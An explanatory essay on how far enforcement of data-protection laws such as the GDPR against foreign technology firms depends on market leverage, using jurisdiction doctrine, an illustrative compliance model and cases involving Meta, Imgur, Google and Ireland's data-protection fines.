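# Enforcing data-protection law against foreign technology firms: how far it depends on market leverage

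## What a regulator can claim and what it can enforce

Data-protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, such as names, location records, browsing histories and photographs of faces. A public body called a data-protection authority (DPA) usually enforces it. The best-known such law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Each EU member state has its own DPA, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

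Many data-protection laws cover companies anywhere in the world that handle local people's data, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. This reach is easier to legislate than to enforce, because a data-protection authority (DPA) can search offices, seize money and compel answers only in its own country. The Dutch DPA, for example, can fine a California company ten million euros for breaking the GDPR, but it cannot itself seize the money from the company's bank account in California.

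Some foreign technology firms nevertheless pay, and change their products to suit the regulator. A common explanation is market leverage, the power a regulator gets from what the firm would lose if it had to leave the market. It is plausible but doesn't fit every case, and testing it requires knowing what the law lets a regulator do without leverage.

### Two kinds of jurisdiction

International lawyers distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, a state's authority to make rules that cover certain people or conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, its authority to compel obedience. The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The *Lotus*, a French steamer, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court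 of Justice, ruled in Turkey's favor.

Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, draws two rules from the judgment. States have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to conduct abroad, within limits the court didn't spell out. But they may not use state power on another state's soil unless a treaty or international custom permits it.

Kastlová, writing for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national DPAs, quotes the legal scholar Christopher Kuner as saying that a state may not even run an investigation in another country to enforce its own administrative law. The company's cooperation isn't enough, because the permission has to come from its government. Dutch inspectors would therefore need American consent to audit a firm in California, even if the firm was willing. Article 55(1) of the GDPR is stricter still. It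 gives each DPA its powers only on the territory of its own member state, so the Irish DPA can't raid an office in Paris any more than one in San Francisco.

Enforcement depends much more on where a firm's people and property are than on its nationality. Kastlová points out that if an American company keeps money in the EU, a data-protection authority can go after that money under ordinary local law. If the company has no property there, she thinks enforcement is "very difficult, if not impossible".

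In 2013, when the GDPR was still a draft, Omer Tene and Christopher Wolf, writing for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, warned that unenforceable legislation brings the law into disrepute. Kuner takes the GDPR's foreign reach to be mostly a way of putting companies on notice. Another scholar, Dan Svantesson, calls this "bark jurisdiction". Kuner and Svantesson both concede that unenforceable rules can still matter to a firm that cares about its reputation.

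The EU's own regulators were more cautious in 2002, when they advised applying the older EU directive to foreign websites only where there was a reasonable prospect of enforcing it. Kastlová objects that this leaves each DPA to estimate its chances of enforcement abroad, which it lacks the capacity to do, and that legislators should have done that work. She seems right that the burden falls on the DPAs. But the wide rule may still be useful, because a firm with nothing in Europe today may want an office there in three years.

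### Which foreign firms the GDPR covers

Article 3 sets out two main ways a firm can fall under the GDPR. Article 3(1) depends on whether the firm has an establishment in the EU, and Article 3(2) on whether a firm without one targets people there. Both apply to "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and to "processors", which handle data on a controller's behalf. Both apply to specific activities, so a company can be subject to the GDPR for one product but not another.

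Recital 22, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, describes an establishment as the effective and real exercise of activity through stable arrangements, whatever their legal form. A subsidiary or a branch qualifies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) allow that a single employee or agent may be enough, if that person acts with sufficient stability. A website does not count as an establishment merely because Europeans can open it.

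Next, the firm must process the data "in the context of the activities of" that establishment, though the local office need not process any data itself. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in *Google Spain* (2014), where Google's Spanish subsidiary sold advertising while its American parent ran the search engine. The court found the two activities inseparable because the advertising made the search engine profitable. The EDPB gives a similar example of a Chinese shopping site that processes all its data in China but has a marketing office in Berlin. Because the office exists to make the site's European sales profitable, the GDPR covers the processing related to those sales.

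Under Article 3(1), whether the GDPR applies does not depend on where the servers are or where the customers live. A French company whose car-sharing app works only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia has to follow the GDPR for all its North African users.

Now take a firm with no establishment in the EU. Article 3(2) covers it in either of two situations.

The first ground is offering goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay. A DPA has to show that the firm meant to serve them. Recital 23 lists evidence such as using a member state's language or currency when taking orders, or mentioning customers there. The EDPB adds advertising campaigns aimed at an EU country, a local domain name like ".de", and delivery to EU addresses. It gives the example of a Turkish photo-album site, which is clearly covered because it is in English, French, Dutch and German, takes euros, and ships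 only to France, Germany and the Benelux countries.

The GDPR's reach depends on where the person is when the firm makes the offer, not on their nationality or residence. A bank that does business only in Taiwan can have German customers there without falling under the GDPR. An Australian news app sold only to Australians also stays outside it when a subscriber takes a holiday in Germany. The EDPB also gives the example of a Swiss university that accepts master's applications from anybody but advertises its summer courses at German and Austrian universities. The GDPR applies to the summer courses but not to the master's programme, which doesn't target the EU.

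The second situation is monitoring people's behaviour, so far as that behaviour takes place in the EU. Recital 24 describes this as tracking people on the internet, especially to build profiles that predict their preferences or inform decisions about them. The EDPB extends this to tracking through wearable devices, cameras and Wi-Fi. An American consultancy that tracks shoppers' phones in a French shopping centre is monitoring their behaviour, even though it has no office in France and its client is the shopping centre.

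Here a DPA doesn't strictly need to prove an intention to target Europeans. The EDPB does think the word "monitoring" implies some purpose behind the collection, so simply gathering data online about people in the EU isn't automatically enough. Behavioural advertising and tracking cookies can be, which brings in a great many companies that have never thought of themselves as doing business in Europe. (Neither targeting test requires a substantial effect inside the EU, one reason Kastlová doubts that a claim this wide is lawful.)

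### The duty to appoint a representative

Article 27 requires a firm covered by Article 3(2) to appoint, in writing, a representative in an EU member state where some of the affected people are. Foreign public bodies are exempt, and so is processing that is occasional, involves no large-scale use of sensitive data, and is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

Having a representative within reach does little to solve the DPA's problem of distance. The representative can be a law firm or consultancy on a service contract, and one representative may act for several companies. The EDPB says that DPAs can send orders and fines to the representative, but the representative is financially liable only for breaches of its own duties, chiefly keeping records of the firm's processing and supplying information on request. It doesn't owe the firm's fine, and its presence doesn't count as an establishment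 of the firm.

Failing to appoint a representative can bring a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, but the firms that fail to appoint one are likely to be those with nothing in Europe to seize. The Dutch DPA fined Locatefamily.com, which Kastlová describes as a US-based company, 525,000 euros for this violation. The question of how to collect the fine prompted her report.

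### Powers and fines

Article 58 gives every DPA the same basic set of powers. To investigate, it can order a firm to hand over information, carry out audits, and get access to personal data, premises and equipment. To correct what it finds, it can:

- warn or reprimand the firm
- order it to bring its processing into line, in a specified way and by a specified date
- order it to erase data
- limit or ban the processing, temporarily or for good
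- suspend data flows to a recipient outside the EU
- impose a fine, on top of any of these or in place of them

The ban looks like the most severe of these powers, because a social network or an advertising business can't operate without processing personal data, but the firm itself has to carry it out. None of the listed powers lets a DPA order an internet provider or an app store to cut the firm off, although Article 58(6) allows national legislators to add powers.

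Article 83 sets the fines, in two tiers. The lower covers mostly organisational duties, Article 27 among them. The upper covers the basic principles of processing, consent, individuals' rights, transfers abroad, and disobeying a DPA's order. For a company with worldwide annual turnover *T*, the upper ceiling is

max(€20 million, 4% × *T*)

using the previous financial year's turnover. If *T* is 100 billion euros, 4% is 4 billion, which is far more than 20 million, so the ceiling is 4 billion euros. In the lower tier the same firm could face up to 2 billion. The percentage takes over from the fixed sum once turnover passes 500 million euros, in both tiers.

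The percentage limit on a fine is based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* explains that Recital 150 ties the word "undertaking" to EU competition law, which treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. A firm therefore can't lower the limit by putting its European business in a small Irish company. When the UK left the EU, it kept the percentages and converted the fixed sums to pounds. The upper tier in the UK's Article 83, *General conditions for imposing administrative fines*, is 17.5 million pounds or 4% of turnover.

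The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so the maximum fine has no fixed relation to what the firm earns in the EU. If the firm with 100 billion euros of turnover made only 3 billion of it there, its maximum fine would exceed a year's EU revenue. DPAs shouldn't be expected to impose the maximum routinely, because every fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the DPA has to weigh the gravity of the breach, whether it was deliberate, the firm's record and how far it cooperated. If one set of linked operations breaks several provisions, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the gravest breach.

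### One lead authority, or all of them

When a firm has offices in several EU countries, Article 56 normally makes the DPA of its "main establishment" the lead authority on cross-border cases and the firm's only point of contact for them. The main establishment is the firm's central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices makes the decisions about data and has the power to carry them out. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all run their European operations from Ireland, which is why the Irish DPA so often leads.

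The lead authority must send a draft decision to the other DPAs concerned, who have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which can issue a binding decision. The firm must then comply at all of its establishments in the Union, so a single case in Dublin can change a product in every member state. This procedure also makes French or German regulators who want quick action against Meta depend heavily on the Irish authority. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws including the GDPR, had not changed this by the spring of 2026. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the GDPR part as still in the legislative process, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the package's greatest weakness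 is its failure to address how enforcement is organised.

The EDPB confirms that a firm with no EU establishment has no lead authority. Every DPA whose residents it targets can therefore investigate and fine it separately. When the Dutch DPA fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI in May 2024, other EU authorities had already sanctioned it, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation*. Such a firm is more exposed legally than Meta, since it may have to fight in many countries at once, but those DPAs may have nothing to seize, whereas Meta has its EU headquarters in Ireland, within reach of the Irish DPA.

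### Similar laws outside Europe

Other countries have made comparable claims. Article 3 of Brazil's 2018 General Data Protection Law (LGPD) covers processing anywhere in the world if its purpose is to offer goods or services to people in Brazil, if it concerns the data of people located there, or if the data were collected there. As written, this is broader than the GDPR, since the last two conditions don't require an offer or monitoring.

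Article 3 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021 is close to the European model. It covers foreign firms that provide products or services to people in China or that analyse and assess their behaviour, and other laws can add further cases. Article 53 requires those firms to set up an office or appoint a representative in the country. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is narrower because section 3 covers processing abroad only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India, with no separate test for monitoring.

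The laws differ more in their penalties than in their reach. China's maximum fine for grave violations is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Brazil's is 2% of the firm's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infraction. A company with worldwide turnover of 100 billion euros therefore faces a maximum fine of less than 10 million euros per infraction in Brazil, compared with 4 billion euros in the EU.

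## Estimating what the firm would lose by leaving

A foreign firm deciding whether to comply weighs more than the maximum fine. Brazil's low cap on fines would hardly worry a very large company, but the prospect of losing every customer in Brazil might. To predict whether such a company will obey, a regulator therefore has to estimate how much of its money the local courts can seize and how much future profit it would give up by leaving.

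### Local assets and local intermediaries

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that states can govern the internet, which several American writers had denied in the 1990s. In their view, a state rarely needs to reach the foreign company itself, because it can act on whatever the company depends on inside the country: its offices, bank accounts and staff, and the intermediaries between the company and its users, such as internet providers, search engines and payment firms. Some people will get around these controls, but Goldsmith and Wu think the controls only have to make the forbidden thing more expensive and more trouble.

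Their opening example is Yahoo. In November 2000 a Paris court ordered the company to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. In January 2001 Yahoo banned such items altogether, and it later persuaded an American court that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the French order in the United States. Why give way to an order that American courts wouldn't enforce? Goldsmith and Wu point to Yahoo's French subsidiary, whose income a French court could have seized. (Yahoo denied that the order was the reason.)

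They concluded that an American blogger with no property in France can ignore French law, while a multinational accepts it in order to do business there. Kohl, a legal scholar, adds that where states look powerless online, they have often given their power away, as many did when they granted platforms sweeping immunities in the 1990s and early 2000s.

These measures work best against a firm that intends to stay. A firm can move its assets, and it may be able to close an office whose property a regulator could seize.

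### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School took up the pull of the market itself. In a 2012 article, and later in a 2020 book, she argued that companies around the world follow EU rules without any treaty obliging them to, and called this the Brussels Effect. She treats it as a market mechanism, as Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains, and sets it apart from coercion through the threat of sanctions. It depends on five conditions:

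- **Market size.** The market has to be large relative to the firm's other markets. An exporter that can easily sell elsewhere has little reason to adapt.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The state needs officials able to write detailed rules and punish those who break them.
- **Strict rules.** If another country's rule is stricter, firms that meet it have already complied with the laxer one.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rule must attach to something that can't move away. Consumers mostly stay where they live, whereas capital can leave for a friendlier country.
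- **Non-divisibility.** It must be cheaper for the firm, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to keep one standard worldwide than to run several.

Market size, regulatory capacity and inelastic targets help to explain why a firm obeys inside the EU. Strictness and non-divisibility explain why the firm then applies the European rule in Ohio or Peru as well. A DPA mainly needs the first explanation, and it's easy to read more than that into the theory.

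Firms responded differently to the GDPR, which is awkward for Bradford's account of divisibility. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, much as Bradford would expect. A month earlier Facebook had moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America out of their contracts with its Irish company, which put them beyond the GDPR. Some American newspapers, among them the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers. Bradford can fairly reply that non-divisibility is a condition of the theory and that it failed in Facebook's case, but then the theory can't predict a firm's response until someone has examined how that firm operates.

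A second difficulty is separating the market's influence from that of everything else the EU does. Patrin (2021), reviewing the book, notes that the EU exports its norms through bilateral and multilateral channels as well as unilateral ones. A government that passes a law resembling the GDPR may be responding to companies that already follow European rules, or it may want an EU decision that lets personal data flow freely to its country. These are different kinds of leverage, and a DPA controls neither.

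Critics also ask what happens as Europe's share of the world economy shrinks. Bradford answers that influence depends on more than economic size. China could have a larger economy than the EU and still have less influence if it had less regulatory capacity or less taste for strict consumer protection.

The bigger limitation here is scope. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) described the EU as the only jurisdiction then able to exert this influence across many areas of law. If Bradford was right, a regulator in Abuja or Ottawa can use her conditions to identify what it lacks, but for little else.

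### Market sovereignty

Svantesson (2014), who coined "bark jurisdiction", makes a more aggressive proposal in *Sovereignty in International Law*. Goldsmith and Wu had written that governments control offshore communications "only by controlling local intermediaries, local assets, and local persons". Svantesson would delete the word "only" because it understates a considerable power.

He lists three things a state could let its courts do to a foreign firm that breaks local law and refuses to appear. They could forbid it to trade in the country. They could declare debts owed to it unenforceable there, so that a local advertiser could refuse to pay its bill and the firm could not collect. Or they could forbid residents or citizens to deal with it. He calls these "market destroying measures". A state that can use them effectively has "market sovereignty" over that market and, he argues, a justified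 claim to jurisdiction over conduct relating to it, without having to work out where an online act took place.

Svantesson's example is a 2013 case from Brazil. Neighbours quarrelled on Facebook about a trespassing dog, and one of them went to court to have possibly defamatory posts removed. Facebook's Brazilian company argued that its American and Irish sister companies controlled the content. The judge gave Facebook 48 hours to remove the posts, or Brazilian telecoms companies would have to block the whole site. Facebook removed them. The commentator Giancarlo Frosio objected that courts should hesitate to shut down a platform used by millions over a single dispute. Svantesson answers that societies also depend on energy companies but don't put them above the law.

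Svantesson concedes that his doctrine would allow very wide claims. He defends it by arguing that the penalty applies only within the country's borders, so a firm that dislikes Brazilian law can leave Brazil and carry on comfortably everywhere else. To do that, the firm must be able to tell who is in Brazil. Svantesson thinks location technology has largely solved this problem, and the French court in the Yahoo case already had expert evidence in 2000 that over 70% of French users' internet addresses were identifiable as French.

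The more serious objection is that market sovereignty bases a state's legal authority on its power. According to *Jurisdiction Unbound*, a 2022 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, powerful countries already set and implement rules for others. This may provide public goods, but it weakens the protection that the law of jurisdiction is supposed to give to other states' sovereignty, so the article calls for new forms of accountability. Market sovereignty would increase powerful countries' control over others. Every state could claim it, but Luxembourg can destroy much less of a firm's market than the United States can. It also doesn't work against a firm that takes data from a country but sells nothing there, because there is no market to destroy. Svantesson himself calls the doctrine "insufficiently developed" and leaves open how to define a market and how trade law would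 treat the measures.

### An illustrative model

Some of this is easier to see with numbers. The model below is an illustration. The firms and the amounts are invented, all in millions of euros. Let

- *V* be the value of the firm's future profit in the market
- *A* its reachable assets, meaning those the regulator's own courts can seize
- *C* the cost of complying
- *F* the penalty
- *p* the chance that the regulator both imposes the penalty and collects it

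The firm has three choices:

- comply: *V* − *C*
- defy the regulator and stay: *V* − *p* × min(*F*, *A* + *V*)
- leave: −*p* × min(*F*, *A*)

The "min" terms are there because a regulator can't collect more than its country's courts can seize. The courts can seize the firm's existing assets whether it stays or leaves, but its future earnings only if it stays.

Suppose that a large platform, a scraper (a company that copies personal data from public web pages and sells it in other countries) and a firm for which this is a minor market all have *F* = 100, *C* = 30 and *p* = 0.5.

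| Firm | *V* | *A* | Comply | Defy | Leave | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 2,000 | 500 | 1,970 | 1,950 | −50 | Complies |
| Scraper | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 | 0 | Defies at no cost |
| Small-market firm | 20 | 5 | −10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | Defies |

A firm prefers complying to defying when the cost of compliance, *C*, is less than *p* × min(*F*, *A* + *V*), where *p* is the probability that the fine is enforced, *F* is the fine, *A* is the firm's assets and *V* is its future profit. The platform complies because compliance costs it 30 and the expected fine is 50. Once *A* + *V* exceeds *F*, a larger market adds no further incentive to comply, so raising *V* to 20,000 would not change the platform's decision. If *p* fell below 0.3, perhaps because appeals dragged on for years, the platform would defy the regulator even in an enormous market.

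A market-access penalty could make compliance worthwhile even without a fine. Suppose defiance carries some chance of a shutdown that would cost the platform its 2,000. If that chance is just over 1.5%, the expected loss exceeds the 30 it would spend on complying. This seems the best argument for Svantesson's measures, provided firms believe a regulator would use them.

If shutdown is certain, defying is worth no more to the small-market firm than leaving. The firm leaves rather than complies, because complying costs 30 and the market is worth only 20. A larger or more certain fine doesn't change that. Leaving does stop the processing of residents' data, which may be all the regulator cares about. If the regulator wants compliance, asking for less would work better. If compliance cost 10, the firm would earn 10 by complying and 7.5 by defying, so it would comply without any threat of shutdown.

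Without a shutdown, leaving is never better for a firm than defying, because leaving gives up all of *V* and reduces the expected fine by at most *p* × *V*. So a firm that says it will leave because of a single past fine is either bluffing or concerned about something besides the fine.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only one country. If a firm complies in one country, other governments may copy the rule, and the firm would then face the compliance cost of 30 in each of them. A firm might therefore sensibly leave a profitable market to deter other governments from adopting the rule.

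The estimate also leaves out reputation, which can raise or lower the loss from leaving. Users elsewhere may think worse of a company for defying a privacy regulator, or for obeying a censor.

Products that can't be split by country are the hardest to fit into this estimate because *C* is no longer a local figure. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld an order against WhatsApp in 2025, the company said in Leadership's *$220m fine judgement will affect our services in Nigeria* that it couldn't run the service in Nigeria, or anywhere, without the infrastructure of its parent, Meta. If complying means rebuilding a product for the whole world at a cost of 2,500, even the platform in the table would leave rather than comply once a shutdown is certain. So non-divisibility helps the EU spread its rules, since the EU's market may be worth a global redesign, but it can work against a smaller country such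 as Nigeria, whose market may not be.

Nor does the regulator have anything to lose in the model. In practice its citizens use the service, and the firm knows it.

### Meta and Canadian news, 2023

Canada's Online News Act, which became law on June 22, 2023, requires large platforms to pay publishers for the news they carry. It gave firms the same choice as a data-protection law, to comply or withdraw. On August 1 Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada, and the block was still in place two years later. The government had estimated that the act would cost Meta about 62 million Canadian dollars a year.

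Canada is a rich country of 40 million people, but the case fits the model quite well if *V* is the value to Meta of news there, which is much smaller than the value of the whole Canadian market. The act covered only platforms that carried news, so Meta could drop the news and keep the users and the advertising. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds.

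Google had also threatened to remove Canadian news, but doing so would have made its search engine worse. In November 2023 it agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, well under the 172 million the government had estimated. The threat didn't exempt Google from the rule, but it probably reduced the payment. A regulator should therefore estimate *V* for whatever the firm can switch off separately.

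### Imgur and the UK, 2025

MediaLab, a California company, owns the image-sharing site Imgur. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote to MediaLab in August 2024 to ask why the site had no age checks, and opened an investigation that December. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) records what followed in unusual detail.

In May 2025 MediaLab was still assessing age checks and their cost. On August 11 it told the ICO that it would withdraw Imgur from the UK by February 2026, because "operations are no longer viable in this region". A week later it brought the date forward to September 30 and dropped the work on age checks, citing the cost and its planned exit. The ICO proposed a fine of 393,000 pounds on September 10. On September 30 Imgur became unavailable in the UK, as did Imgur pictures embedded in other websites.

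Biometric Update's *ICO hits Imgur owner with £250K fine for mishandling children's data* attributes the withdrawal to worry about the coming fine. That is probably not the whole explanation, because MediaLab announced its exit a month before the ICO proposed an amount. The ICO's *Update on Imgur investigation* (2025) called the exit "a commercial decision".

MediaLab had no UK office or employees, only a hired representative, so *A* was close to zero. Under the basic model, it should have stayed and ignored the ICO, like the small-market firm. Instead it left, as that firm does when it expects a shutdown or a stream of further penalties. MediaLab may have expected more trouble because the UK's Online Safety Act had just introduced its own child-protection duties, enforced by a different regulator that can ask courts to block a site. It may also have left simply because a company with lawyers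 and advertisers doesn't like to break the law openly, a motive the model doesn't include.

The fine, announced on February 5, 2026, was 247,590 pounds. The legal maximum was 17.5 million, so using it as *F* would have overestimated the fine by a factor of about 70. MediaLab had already left the UK when it accepted the ICO's provisional findings and promised a children's risk assessment and age controls before any relaunch there. That would be odd for a firm with nothing to seize, unless it valued being able to return. The ICO got the processing stopped and obtained a conditional promise, and British users lost the site.

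### Google and China, 2010

Google opened a censored Chinese search site, google.cn, in 2006. On January 12, 2010, it announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems and targeted the Gmail accounts of human-rights activists, and that it would no longer censor its results. China wouldn't accept an uncensored service, and on March 22 Google began sending google.cn visitors to its Hong Kong site. It kept some of its engineers and advertising staff on the mainland.

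China had 384 million internet users at the end of 2009, more than any other country, and it could shut a search engine down. Google held about a third of the Chinese search market. Analysts put its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, which was small next to its worldwide revenue of $23.7 billion but had much growth to come. Compliance also cost Google little money, since it had been censoring for four years and already had the systems.

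On commercial numbers alone, then, Google should have stayed and censored its results, as Microsoft's Bing did. The model can accommodate Google's exit only if *C* includes the damage to its reputation elsewhere, the danger to its users and its founders' dislike of the arrangement. These are reasonable to include, but nobody could have put a figure on them beforehand, and a value of *C* worked out afterwards could fit any outcome. It's better to count this case as evidence against the model and against the idea that a big enough market compels firms to obey.

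### Meta's threat to leave Nigeria, 2024–26

On July 19, 2024, Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million. DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024) lists the accusations, including abuse of a dominant position and sharing Nigerians' personal data without permission. In February 2025, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) fined Meta another $32.8 million and issued detailed orders on consent and transfers of data abroad. A penalty from the advertising regulator brought the total to about $290 million.

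On April 25, 2025, a tribunal upheld the FCCPC's fine and gave Meta 60 days to pay (Nairametrics, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 million fine*, 2025). Meta threatened to withdraw its services. The FCCPC called the threat "a calculated move" to turn the public against the regulator (Nairametrics, *FCCPC reacts to Meta's threat of exiting Nigeria over $220 million fine*, 2025).

The model mostly supports the FCCPC. A past fine is no reason to leave, and Meta had a lot to lose by leaving. It doesn't publish its Nigerian revenue, but its revenue per user gives a crude ceiling. In late 2023 it earned about five dollars a quarter from each Facebook user outside North America, Europe and Asia. For the 60 million Nigerians whose data the NDPC said were affected, that comes to 1.2 billion dollars a year. The real figure is surely far lower, as Nigerian advertising is cheap and many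 of those people may use only WhatsApp. Even a tenth of that ceiling would exceed the FCCPC's fine within two years. The NDPC's orders were probably the more serious threat, since Meta's advertising depends on the practices they restricted.

Meta didn't leave. Techpoint Africa's *Meta and FCCPC continue tussle* (2025) reported that two months after the deadline, all three services were still running and it was unclear whether Meta had paid.

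In early 2022 Meta warned its investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if regulators stopped it sending data to the United States. It didn't leave Europe, just as it didn't leave Nigeria. The FCCPC was not quite right to complain, in a statement carried by Technology Times, that Meta had "obeyed" when Texas and the EU fined it, without threatening to leave.

Meta did much better in its dispute with the NDPC. *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026) is a Premium Times report on the settlement of October 30, 2025, which the newspaper obtained. The NDPC gave up the whole fine and set aside its orders, which had required Meta to obtain express consent for behavioural advertising and to stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta only had to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, respect duties the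 law already imposed on it, and pay the NDPC's lawyers.

The exit threat may have helped achieve this. The NDPC's spokesman said afterwards that the commission wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses", which sounds as if it was worried about losing one. But Meta was also suing the NDPC for denying it a fair hearing, and that complaint wasn't frivolous. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Lagos court struck down the advertising regulator's 60 billion naira penalty partly on the same ground. The NDPC may have settled because it expected to lose. If so, it lacked what Bradford calls regulatory capacity, which a larger market wouldn't have supplied.

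The 220 million dollar fine has survived longer. By September 2026 Meta had lost its first appeal and was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the FCCPC, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). The model fits Meta's decision to stay, but it treats *F* and *C* as fixed, while in Nigeria the two sides were bargaining over both.

The same month, a Lagos judge ruled in a separate privacy suit that Meta can't rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for profiling them for advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, reports that the judge gave the company eight weeks to comply. The $100,000 is trivial for Meta, but the ruling applies to the practice that the NDPC had stopped trying to change.

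## Fining a firm that has offices and assets in the market

*Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Ireland's DPA, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), had imposed about 4.5 billion euros in fines and companies had paid barely 20 million, under half of one percent. So little had been paid even though Meta, Google and TikTok ought to be easy firms for a DPA to fine. Irish courts can reach the money they keep in Dublin, and none of them would plausibly give up the whole European market to avoid a fine. In the terms of the model, both *A* and *V* are enormous.

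A lack of market leverage can't explain this, since the DPC's decisions apply across the EU. Most of the explanation is in Irish procedure.

### From inquiry to payment

Once the DPC has dealt with the other DPAs' objections and issued its final decision, the firm has 28 days to appeal. If the firm doesn't appeal, the DPC must still ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. The DPC can send a payment notice only after the court confirms the fine, and the firm then has another 28 days to pay. The money goes to the Irish government's central fund.

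Under section 142 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, an appeal automatically suspends the fine until the court has decided, so the firm doesn't have to persuade a judge that paying early would harm it. Any company willing to pay its lawyers can therefore delay payment for as long as the courts take.

TikTok's case over its transfers of European users' data to China shows which stages of enforcement take the most time. Most of these dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok application to stay data transfer suspension*.

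| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| DPC opens inquiry | September 14, 2021 | |
| Draft decision goes to other DPAs | February 21, 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
| DPC announces 530 million euro fine | May 2, 2025 | 10 weeks |
| TikTok appeals | May 27, 2025 | 25 days |
| High Court rules on the appeal | June 2026 | about 13 months |

TikTok's inquiry took three and a half years, which was not unusual. The DPC appears to number its inquiries by the year and month in which they opened (this one is IN-21-9-2), so its list of fines can be used to estimate roughly how long they took. For the ten technology-firm entries with such a number, the time from inquiry to decision ranges from 19 months to just over six years, with a median of about three years.

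Consulting the other DPAs can add several months, though it sometimes improves the outcome. In December 2020 the DPC circulated a draft that proposed fining WhatsApp 30 to 50 million euros. Eight authorities objected, the dispute went to the EDPB, and in August 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp 225 million euros.

WhatsApp's appeal against that fine was still pending in April 2026. The DPC has said that many of its other fines depend on a related WhatsApp case at the EU's Court of Justice, about whether a company can challenge an EDPB decision directly in the EU courts. The DPC fined LinkedIn 310 million euros in October 2024, and in 2026 Ireland's Supreme Court was preparing to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in LinkedIn's challenge (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026).

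A firm that contests a large fine might therefore pay five to nine years after the inquiry opens. That is a guess, because by April 2026 the DPC had collected no fine above 17 million euros.

### What Ireland has collected

The DPC's list, as updated on April 20, 2026, has 35 fines totaling 4,038,254,500 euros. The DPC had collected 21 of them, totaling about 20.1 million euros. Meta paid 17 million of that for a single fine from March 2022, and Twitter paid 450,000. The rest came mostly from Irish bodies such as banks, councils, a university and the child-protection agency.

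Twelve of the fines, worth 4.018 billion euros, were under appeal, and two small ones, worth 127,500 euros together, were waiting for a court to confirm them. The DPC could not yet legally collect these. Of the fines not under appeal, it had collected more than 99% by value. This doesn't prove that Meta will pay 1.2 billion euros when its appeal ends, because organisations that don't appeal are the ones most willing to pay. But the DPC said in January 2026 that it considered none of its fines uncollectable, which seems reasonable given that the firms have their headquarters in Dublin.

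The collection rate has been falling because fines keep growing while payments have barely increased. By the end of October 2024, companies had paid €19.9 million of €3.26 billion in fines, or 0.6%, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines levied* (2024). The DPC collected roughly €200,000 more over the next year and a half.

The DPC has collected every fine it imposed in 2020, according to its list. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports payments of 75,000 euros against the 785,000 imposed that year, which could suggest that even small fines went unpaid. The newspaper's yearly figures fit the list well if they count payments by the year they arrived, not the year the fines were imposed.

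The list has grown since April, but it doesn't yet include Google's 403 million euro fine of September or the 11 million euro fine that the DPC imposed on Tinder on October 13. By mid-November, Tinder had challenged its fine in the High Court (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026).

Ireland's record largely determines Europe's, since Ireland issued nine of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to CMS, a law firm that tracks them. Comparable totals for other countries are hard to find, but individual cases suggest that the courts' rules matter a good deal. In Britain, too, the regulator, the ICO, can't recover a fine while an appeal is running. It fined TikTok 12.7 million pounds in 2023 over children's data, and TikTok dropped its appeal and agreed to pay only in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m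 child data fine* (2026).

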